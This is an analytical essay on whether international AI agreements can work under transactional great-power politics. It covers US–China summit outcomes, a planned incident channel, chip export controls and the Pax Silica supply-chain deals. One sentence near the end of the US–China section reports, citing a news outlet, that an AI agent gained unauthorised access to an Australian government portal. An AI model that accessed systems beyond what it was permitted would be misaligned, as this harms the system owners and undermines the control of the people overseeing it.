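# Whether international AI agreements are feasible under transactional great-power politics

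## What would count as a feasible AI agreement between states?

An international AI agreement is an arrangement in which two or more governments make commitments about how they, or companies under their jurisdiction, develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. It can range from a treaty with inspectors to a promise to meet again next year. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies. Some of these bodies would only establish scientific facts. Others would set norms, coordinate national regulation, respond to emergencies, run joint research, distribute access to the technology or enforce limits on it.

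No world government would enforce an AI agreement between states. Political scientists call world politics anarchic in this sense, and Robert Keohane argued in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986) that whatever brings about cooperation between states must therefore fit with their sovereignty and their habit of looking after themselves. Governments join and keep agreements for their own reasons. Those reasons change when the strongest states treat diplomacy as a series of separate deals, as critics say the United States does under President Donald Trump.

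### Deals and general rules

*The rise of transactionalism in international relations* (Bashirov and Yilmaz, 2020), a study of Turkey's relations with the European Union, gives a usable definition of transactional foreign policy. A transactional government prefers bilateral relations to multilateral ones, puts quick wins ahead of long-term planning, sees the world as zero-sum (whatever one side gains, the other loses), keeps values out of its policy and has no grand strategy. This is narrower than plain self-interest. A column in the Indian newspaper OrissaPOST contrasts Trump's approach with realism, the school that explains foreign policy by power and interest. A realist government looks to the long term and uses alliances and institutions where it can, while a transactional one avoids or even breaks them.

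Bashirov and Yilmaz also write that reciprocity is absent from the transactional worldview. This cannot be literally true, because a deal is an exchange, but it does fit one of the two kinds of reciprocity that Keohane distinguishes in his article in *International Organization*. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equivalent value. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, the partner is a group more than any one state, and exchanges depend largely on a sense of obligation. Keohane drew partly on the sociologist Peter Blau, who had contrasted economic exchange, where the parties fix the benefits exactly and need no trust, with social exchange, where favours follow one another over time. A transactional government does without the diffuse kind. On this reading, transactional diplomacy is foreign policy run as a series of separate exchanges, usually with one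 partner at a time, each of which should bring benefits soon.

In a hypothetical case, country A makes advanced AI chips, and country B refines minerals that A's factories need. A agrees to license the sale of 50,000 chips to B every quarter, and B agrees to ship A 1,000 tonnes of minerals. Customs officers in both countries can check the quantities, and A stops issuing licences if B stops shipping minerals. Country C, which has neither chips nor minerals, receives nothing and has no obligations.

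Suppose instead that A, B, C and a dozen others agree that every member will report any serious AI incident to all the others within three days. The first member to report is embarrassed and gets nothing in return that week. It benefits later, when other members send warnings, but nobody can predict who will send them or how useful they will be. C can join on the same terms as A. A member that hides an incident cheats all the others a little, so no single partner has an obvious way to retaliate.

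The incident rule is multilateral in the sense used by Ruggie (1992) in *Multilateralism*. Keohane had defined multilateralism as the coordination of policy among three or more states. Ruggie thought counting states missed the point and added that the coordination must rest on "generalized" principles, rules that specify proper conduct for a class of actions regardless of who the parties are or what suits them in a particular case.

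Ruggie's test case was the trade system that Hjalmar Schacht built for Nazi Germany from 1934. Germany negotiated goods, quantities and prices separately with each partner. It often bought more than it sold, then made the partner spend the credit on overpriced German goods or on investment in Germany, which left the partner doubly dependent. Ruggie observed that the system would still have been bilateral even if such agreements had covered the entire globe.

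After the war, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also negotiated many of their tariff cuts in pairs, but under the most-favoured-nation rule, a country that lowered a tariff for one member had to lower it for all. Because of this clause about third parties, two-sided bargaining produced a general rule rather than another web of private bargains. Country A could write a similar clause by offering chip licences on equal terms to any state that adopts incident reporting.

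Ruggie called multilateralism "a highly demanding institutional form" and expected it to be rarer than the alternatives, since members have to keep the rule even when it does not suit them and trust that the benefits will even out. The record on AI so far fits that expectation. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) applied Ruggie's definition to the field and found plenty of shared principles across many overlapping institutions (a "regime complex"), but the commitments were nonbinding soft law and states kept control of the decisions.

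### The forms an agreement can take

In international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go to the Senate, and call other binding agreements "executive agreements" (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, written for the US Congress). States can also make agreements that have no legal force of their own.

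| Form | Legal force | What it takes on the US side |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binding | A two-thirds vote in the Senate, then ratification by the president |
| Executive agreement | Binding | The president's decision, on the authority of an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers |
| Political commitment, such as a summit statement | None in international law; moral and political pressure only | A decision by the president or an agency |
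| Technical standard, such as a common method for testing models | None of its own; a law or contract can make it compulsory | Agreement among experts and companies, often in a standards body |
| Standing dialogue | None; it settles who meets, and how often | Officials willing to attend |

Mulligan cites an estimate that executive agreements make up more than 90 percent of the binding agreements the United States enters. Presidents now send the Senate few treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2023) reports that Bill Clinton sent about twenty-three a year, Barack Obama about five a year, and Trump five in total during the first three and a half years of his first term. Executive agreements have also declined, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 62 in 2022. Non-binding agreements have taken their place, and Bradley and colleagues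 collected and coded more than three thousand American ones. They appeal to presidents because they can deal with practically any subject and need no vote in Congress. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

A non-binding agreement can contain precise terms, deep obligations and even an enforcement mechanism. It works through reciprocity and reputation, as many binding agreements do in practice. It can also precede a binding agreement. Bradley and colleagues cite two declarations by the Baltic Sea states, from 1988 and 1992, that prepared the way for a binding convention on the sea's environment.

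Negotiators nevertheless have reasons to want a binding text. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists some: a breach does more damage to a state's reputation and may bring penalties, domestic courts may help with enforcement, and a government that binds itself signals that it is serious. Parties sometimes disagree about whether a text is binding, as when the United States regarded the Iran deal as non-binding and Iran insisted that it was binding.

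This matters for AI mostly because a president's successor can drop a political commitment without a vote in Congress, just as the president could make it without one.

### Four tests of feasibility

Asked whether an AI agreement is feasible, people often answer different questions. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. Can the parties reach it, given what each wants and what each could get without it?
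2. Can they check whether the others comply?
3. Can it widen beyond the states that first made it?
4. Can it survive a change of government, or a shift in power between the parties?

The hypothetical bargain over chips and minerals does well on the first two, because both sides want something now and can count what arrives. But it cannot expand to include C, which has nothing to sell, and it lasts only as long as A needs the minerals and B cannot make the chips. The incident rule has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is harder to reach and much harder to check, since outsiders may not know about an unreported incident, but a new member can take on the same duty as the rest.

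A real agreement can meet some tests of feasibility and fail others. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer sceptical of treaties, gives the Iran deal as an example in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. The deal was narrow, China and Russia joined it, and Iran mostly complied, but it did not last.

The tests also conflict with one another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyzes a hypothetical agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke assumes that the signatories have no technical means of stopping each other from violating the agreement, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Governments change their minds about AI quickly, and Finke expects them to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out and to be more likely to violate one that leaves them too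 little sovereignty. The proposal therefore includes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, at four months' notice. That right makes the agreement easier to sign but also gives a later government a lawful way to end it.

Verifying limits on AI development might require giving outsiders access to a company's training process or to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as well as some oversight of where chips go. Leicht points out that successful agreements on civil technology have mostly avoided sharing anything so sensitive, and concludes that AI agreements are closer to disarmament agreements in this respect. This is a strong argument against caps on training, but a much weaker one against an incident-reporting rule or a common testing standard, which can work without access to the weights.

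### Why the United States and China matter most

Leicht writes that most international AI agreements "would be a farce" without the United States. American companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States also controls a major part of the supply chain for compute, the specialised computing power used to train and run these models. It can limit how much compute other countries get through export controls, which ban the sale of advanced chips to certain buyers or require a licence for it. Smaller states that want American chips and models are therefore wary of backing an agreement that the US government dislikes. China matters because it is the only close competitor. A limit that excluded China would slow American companies without binding their nearest rival, which is one reason why the US–China summits of 2025 and 2026 matter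 more for AI agreements than larger gatherings.

How close a competitor China is depends on the measure. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and described the performance gap as effectively closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the United States still produced more models by the same index's count, 50 to China's 30.

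Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between American and Chinese models in months and finds the two countries less evenly matched. Every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

The two results are compatible, because when the best models score close together near the top of a scale, a difference of two or three percent can still take months to make up. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a 2026 analysis of seventeen benchmarks, found that models anyone can download lagged the best closed models by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. That gap is different from the one between the two countries, but it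 suggests that published scores may understate how far behind the trailing country is. A lead of several months is therefore a reasonable working estimate.

The size of the US lead over China in AI makes negotiation difficult. Washington may fear that any pause would give away its lead, and Beijing may suspect that a limit would keep it in second place. Game theorists study this kind of standoff as a problem of mutual restraint.

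### Two opposed starting positions

Sceptics hold that transactional politics makes general rules impossible. A government that bargains with each partner separately gains from treating them differently, and it would lose that advantage under a rule that applies to everyone. Leicht adds that the United States needs very little from other countries on AI itself. It could regulate its own companies at home, and it mostly wants other things from abroad, such as manufacturing or military bases. Governments also revise their view of AI faster than diplomats can finish a treaty. Leicht therefore expects international governance to be "narrow, transactional, and reactive", the product of late-night crisis summits.

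The opposing view is that rules can begin as bargains. GATT members negotiated in pairs, and the Baltic states started with declarations. Leicht partly concedes this, noting that many temporary treaties have laid the groundwork for broader institutions.

GATT is the best precedent for optimists about AI agreements, but American preferences helped make it possible. Ruggie argued that multilateral arrangements spread after the war less because one country dominated than because that country was the United States, which then wanted an order built on general rules. Bargains between pairs of countries became common tariffs because the most-favoured-nation clause extended them to every member, and the United States favoured the clause. Optimists need a mechanism that would extend bilateral AI deals in the same way even when the strongest party does not particularly want it.

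## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what was bargained alongside it?

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, in Busan, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They expect to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. On AI, the meetings produced a dialogue between officials, a promise to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and a spoken understanding about military AI, known only from one American official's account. Neither government has accepted a limit on the models it may build or the compute it may use. The trade commitments from the same meetings are much more specific, and several concern the chips and minerals that AI depends on.

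### From Busan to Beijing

The leaders' meeting in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 was about a trade war. China had answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The controls cut supplies to the United States and other countries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. At the meeting, China suspended its latest rare-earth controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its newest restriction, a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

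AI barely came up. Xi listed it among the fields where the two countries might cooperate, along with fighting money laundering and infectious diseases. Trump said afterwards that they had talked about chips, but not about Blackwell, Nvidia's best AI chips at the time. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip of the previous generation, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. He presented this as his own decision, and China promised nothing on AI in return.

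AI became a topic of its own when Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. The account again comes from an American official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the bargaining with China. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to stop criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent added that the United States had to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of this lead.

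Misuse by non-state actors is an easy subject to start with because both governments fear it and neither has to slow down its own companies to oppose it. Yet neither government mentioned the protocol in the passages on AI that they released after their next summit.

### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026, before Xi's state visit to Washington, each government dismissed warnings about AI as a ploy to help the other. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had argued that regulating frontier AI would require cooperation between the two countries. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

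On 24 September, the day of the main talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi then said at the White House that AI must develop "always under human control", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign of some openness to boundaries. The two positions may be closer than they appear, because a government can endorse human control without adopting any rule.

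The White House released its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council released its own a day later. ChinaTechNews quotes the passages on AI from both lists, and they match closely. Under both, the two countries will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

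The American and Chinese versions differ in three ways. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while the State Council wrote that they agreed on the establishment of a China–US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Chinese passage also uses "AI" throughout where the American one uses "SI".

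The last difference, over the name, could mislead a reader. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI of every kind, but AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the American name suggests a dialogue about such systems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text suggests that they had not, or that Beijing saw no need to act on the agreement. The disagreement over the name does little harm by itself, but it shows how each government can publish its own version of a non-binding agreement.

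The word "next" in both versions implies an earlier exchange, and officials had already discussed AI the weekend before the summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes that discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on the incident channel at those meetings.

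Some observers compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The same gaps remained in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reviewed the public statements. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

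The channel still lacks most of the terms that would make reporting through it a rule. The hypothetical agreement in the previous section required a report of every serious incident within three days. The channel has no published threshold for reporting, so an American official who learned that an American model had broken into computers abroad would have to decide whether telling Beijing was required, optional or unauthorized.

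### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The main AI news came a day later, when Bessent gave a television interview in the United States. He said the presidents agreed that people must always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that it should not act autonomously in major military actions. He also described the agreement as being that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

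The first version covers every military decision in which AI has a part, down to the choice of a single target, while the second covers only the start of a major operation. An army could keep the second commitment and still let software choose targets once a general had given the order. Neither version defines involvement. Both would go further than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons.

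The official Chinese account does not confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi had used nearly the same phrase in Washington. His general principle is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua does not apply it to weapons or military decisions, or mention a military agreement between the presidents.

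No joint text has surfaced either. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did agree to a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but on other subjects. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes it as United Nations reform, more fuel, less interference from international courts and a promise never to fight a nuclear war. The presidents could therefore put shared principles in writing that day, but AI is not among those reported.

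Some outlets reported a second result, an agreement on guardrails for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that they "didn't get into the definition". The exact words are doubtful because BigGo's quotations seem to have been translated into another language and back. BigGo quotes Trump calling the trade relationship "very unbalanced", while *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes him calling it "very lopsided".

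The substance has better support. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also reports Trump saying he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026) cites a third interview, with Fox News, in which Trump said they would work on reasonable rules. But these are all Trump's accounts of a conversation, and Xinhua reported no agreement on guardrails. Before meeting Xi, Trump told the APEC gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

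It is unclear whether the two sides held the dialogue itself in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent expected the dialogue to advance in Shenzhen and the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the talks were still to come. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of the interview that followed mentions a session.

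### What else was on the table

The table lists the AI results of each meeting alongside its other business. Most of the figures for Washington come from ABC News, and those for Shenzhen from AsiaOne and Ng.

| Meeting | AI | Trade, farm goods and fuel | Chips and rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | Xi names AI as a possible field of cooperation | One-year truce; US tariff over fentanyl halved from 20 to 10 percent; by the American account, China to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year through 2028 | China's newest rare-earth controls and a US blacklist rule both suspended for a year |
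| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on guardrails; a planned protocol against misuse by non-state actors | A Board of Trade to settle tariff cuts | H200 sales already open to licensing |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Dialogue; promise of an incident channel | Truce extended by two months, to 10 January 2027; work continues on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods each way; China to import at least 10 million tonnes of US coal in 2027 and 2028 | Further work to bring rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" |
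| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Understanding on military AI, by Bessent's account | Trump asks for more farm purchases; no tariff cuts finalised | New US chip restrictions on 16 November; H200 still the best chip China can buy under licence |

The $30 billion is the value of the goods on which each country would lower tariffs, and the saving in duties would be much smaller. The goods are deliberately uncontroversial, such as farm products and holiday decorations, but progress has been slow even on these. The White House said in September that the Board of Trade had begun work, but according to Ng its first formal meeting was held by video on 13 November. AsiaOne expects the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to be left to the Miami meeting.

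On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting had let companies in China get around export controls by training models on hardware they were not allowed to import. Bessent said after the summit that the new measures had curtailed this remote access.

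The timing of the restrictions is hard to interpret, because Washington may have had domestic reasons to look strict that week, whatever it wanted from Xi.

### Did either side pay for the AI commitments?

Political scientists call it issue linkage when a government makes a concession on one subject conditional on a concession on another. In a clear example at Busan, China eased its controls on rare earths and the United States eased a rule on technology exports, each for one year, and either could retaliate if the other broke the deal. No AI commitment since then has visibly been exchanged for a concession of that kind.

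The United States does not appear to have traded looser chip controls for Chinese cooperation on AI safety. That would be the obvious bargain, since China objects to the controls, but under it China's access to chips should have improved as the AI talks advanced. Instead, Trump opened sales of the H200 before China had promised anything on AI, and his administration tightened the restrictions after the September agreement and three days before Shenzhen.

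China did not visibly withhold cooperation on AI in response, either. Xi met Trump as planned and called for closer coordination on AI risks. If Bessent is right, Xi also went further than before on military AI. But if China put off the November session of the dialogue because of the chip restrictions, that would be evidence of linkage.

The H200 may also have become weak leverage. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who are trying to build up their own supply of chips, and judged that China was probably many years behind. He was defending the policy, so he had reason to play down what China was missing. But a licence is worth little as a concession if the other side hardly uses it, and the small number of orders is at least consistent with that.

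The United States does not appear to have accepted the AI dialogue in exchange for rare earths, either. In September the White House could report only continued work on American concerns about supply, and BigGo still listed the dispute as unresolved after Shenzhen.

A simpler explanation is that both sides make the same AI commitments, which are to talk, to send warnings and to keep a person involved. Equal promises need no separate concession to balance them, whereas a one-sided promise, such as China's to import American coal, usually does. The AI commitments also require little of either side. A side that had made concessions to get an incident channel would probably have insisted on knowing who would answer it.

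A private understanding is still possible. The same officials handled AI and trade at the same consultations, and the two governments announced the results together. Bessent, who also had trade terms to settle, pressed for the channel at those talks. But the Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions, and Bessent, who heads a different department, had spoken openly of differences between the two departments over chip policy. That division makes a carefully balanced exchange of chips for AI safety less likely.

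The AI commitments probably do depend on the truce, but more loosely than in a sale, since neither government has to make concessions for the AI talks as long as the wider relationship holds. Both governments present the commitments as part of what they call a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", which also covers trade, drugs and military communication. A government that wanted to show displeasure over tariffs could easily cancel a meeting on AI. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and a lapse would test the dialogue better than the warm atmosphere of the summits does.

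### By-product or working channel?

One reading of this record is that AI has become a minor by-product of trade talks. The Treasury led for the United States, and the only exchange that both governments have acknowledged took place during economic consultations. The trade commitments include tonnages, dollar amounts and dates, while the only date given for AI is that of the next conversation, and the two governments worded even that differently. Reuters concluded that Trump's trip to Asia, which ended in Shenzhen, had produced "few tangible victories".

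Summits also favor subjects that allow quick results. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. On this view, AI stays on the agenda because a dialogue requires little of either side and lets both leaders appear responsible. Much also depends on the two leaders personally, which is a weakness in an arrangement meant to outlast them. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

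The more hopeful reading is that the United States and China are building their first working channel on AI. Biden's officials held a round of talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, but a standing line for reporting incidents would be new, and both governments have promised it in nearly identical words. China's government has also spoken well of the dialogue, as Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported two days after the texts came out.

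The wider September package also supports this reading. The two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The presidents later agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua.

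Bessent has also given a reason why such a channel could survive fierce competition. He argues that American companies should keep their lead, but that a rule requiring a human to take part in launching a major operation has "nothing to do with competition". Warnings about incidents are similar, because neither country has to give up a better model to tell the other that one has gone wrong, although it may have to reveal something embarrassing or useful. Agreeing on such rules and warnings is a narrower aim than restraining AI development, and a more realistic one for two governments that both want to win.

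On the evidence up to early December 2026, the first reading fits the results better. The channel has no known staff, thresholds or procedures, so it is not yet working, and the military understanding is too uncertain for anyone to hold China to it. But AI commitments that began as a by-product of trade talks can still grow. The series of summits gave officials deadlines, and between May and September it led them from a remark by Bessent to commitments that both governments published. Named contacts and a written definition of an incident would be real progress, even if the two countries never agreed on a limit.

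The channel is bilateral. According to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If the channel had existed then, the United States might have used it to warn China, but the arrangement does not include Australia.

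## What do bilateral technology deals and leverage do to wider rules?

Australia has no part in the channel between Washington and Beijing, but in November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other governments in signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other eight as India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. Many governments now deal with the leading AI powers through agreements like this one, about who may buy chips, build data centres or use the best models.

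Bilateral technology deals are mainly about supply, but they can also affect general rules on AI. They may make partners too dependent on a supplier to press for rules it dislikes, or spread common terms from one deal to the next.

### How a supply chain becomes leverage

The simplest leverage comes from trade between two countries, when one needs something it can buy only from the other. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes another kind, which comes from a country's position in a network. Companies looking for efficiency tend to converge on a few hubs, because a service is worth more when many others already use it. A government with authority over a hub then has power over everyone who depends on that hub.

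Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange payments abroad. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. Its users grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Although nobody designed SWIFT as a weapon, a bank that loses access to it has great difficulty paying anyone abroad, and in 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, had Iranian banks cut off.

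A government can exploit a hub by monitoring what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or by shutting others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. For instance, the United States could collect data from the American companies that carry much of the world's internet traffic, but it had no legal mechanism for making them cut other countries off. Countries that share control of the hubs have to act together to exploit them.

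AI has choke points of different strengths. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips, but a Taiwanese company makes them using machines from a Dutch one. To restrict chip sales, Washington therefore needs either its allies' help or rules that cover foreign goods made with American technology, and it has used both. Export controls are the domestic institution that was missing in the internet case.

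| What the partner needs | Who can withhold it | What the supplier can learn | What the partner can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The US government, with the few other countries that make chips and chipmaking machines | Who buys the chips and where they should be | Smuggle, rent computing power abroad, or build an industry over many years |
| Cloud computing | The companies that own the data centres, and the governments over them | Who rents computing power, and how much | Change provider, or build data centres at home, which again need chips |
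| Closed models | The developer and its government | How customers use the model | Switch to another model, or download an open one |

In one respect, cloud access gives a supplier more leverage than chips do. A provider can end cloud service in an afternoon, but a chip keeps working after delivery, whatever its owner does. AI models give the least leverage of the three because customers can often replace one within weeks.

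The target may give in, or it may start looking for a way around the hub. Farrell and Newman write that when the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, China's government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chipmakers and turned to building its own capacity.

### What the American deals contain

The agreements with Gulf states come closest to a plain exchange. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership that would bring advanced American chips to a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House's summary, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones, and stop chips from being diverted. That November the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's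 top chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Those conditions concern security, meaning who gets hold of the technology. A data centre could meet every condition on chip diversion and still train a dangerous model. Safety rules would apply to the models themselves, for example by specifying which tests a developer must run before release or which accidents it must report.

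Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on AI supply chains, is looser and much larger. Its founding declaration, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers areas from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", and of acting against dumping and overcapacity. The text does not name China, though the United States regularly makes these complaints about it.

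The declaration doesn't commit any signatory to specific quantities, and most of its verbs ("encourage", "seek", "endeavor") are ones lawyers choose to avoid creating an obligation. It calls trustworthy AI systems essential but doesn't define them, and it doesn't require anyone to test models or report incidents.

A second text, the AI Opportunity statement of June 2026, does address regulation. Its signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI, according to the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) interprets this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. Partners may also gain. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to widen access to computing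 power and explore exporting AI systems together.

The San Francisco Declaration is a security agreement. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it provides for five working groups to coordinate the protection of technology and infrastructure, but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The partners agreed to treat the protection of supply chains as "a shared endeavour", in the words of Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Combs says the aim is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Work on misuse could in time lead to something like a safety rule.

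Washington also has a programme to sell American AI abroad. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of American companies can propose complete export packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government helps to finance the ones it selects. Each package must include security measures for its models, mainly to protect them from attack. Lokmat Times reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, promoted the programme alongside that initiative. Buyers get a working system without having to assemble it, and their later purchases will probably be American as well.

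Helberg presents all this as a defence against leverage. "Dependency is vulnerability", he warned in a speech reported by New India Abroad, and at a signing he said that the partners "say no to weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. His argument has some merit for a country that now relies on Chinese minerals or equipment, but a partner that buys the full American stack escapes that reliance by becoming more dependent on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers already describe Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce choke points in the chip supply chain.

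### What China offers its partners

China cannot match the offer of advanced chips because it is short of them. It offers developing countries training, infrastructure and models that they can run without anyone's permission. Its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented at the United Nations in 2024, promised courses and technical cooperation. The plan was not binding, but it also supported a common framework for assessing AI risks under the United Nations, a safety element that Pax Silica's founding text lacks. China has since promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization.

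Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models. Published weights appeal to governments that fear being cut off, because nobody can recall a model that a government has already downloaded. For the same reason, these weights give Beijing little of the leverage that Washington gets from chips. China's leverage comes mainly from rare earths.

Chinese criticism of the American deals focuses on who they exclude. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain. The complaint is fair but incomplete. China's rare-earth controls had also hurt countries outside its dispute with the United States, so partners of either power have reason to worry about what that power might withhold.

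### How deals could crowd out general rules

Leicht expects middle powers to avoid any process that China leads, because Washington would view it with suspicion and they want to keep their access to American chips. Their own proposals are also risky, because the leading AI powers may see them as a ploy to help laggards catch up.

The AI Opportunity statement could be an example of this pressure. Kertai (2026) reports in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* that thirty-five countries had signed it by August 2026. They signed under an initiative that controls something they want. But many governments favour light regulation anyway, and signing does not show whether a country gave up a stricter rule to get chips. It would be better evidence if a government dropped a safety law during negotiations over chip supply.

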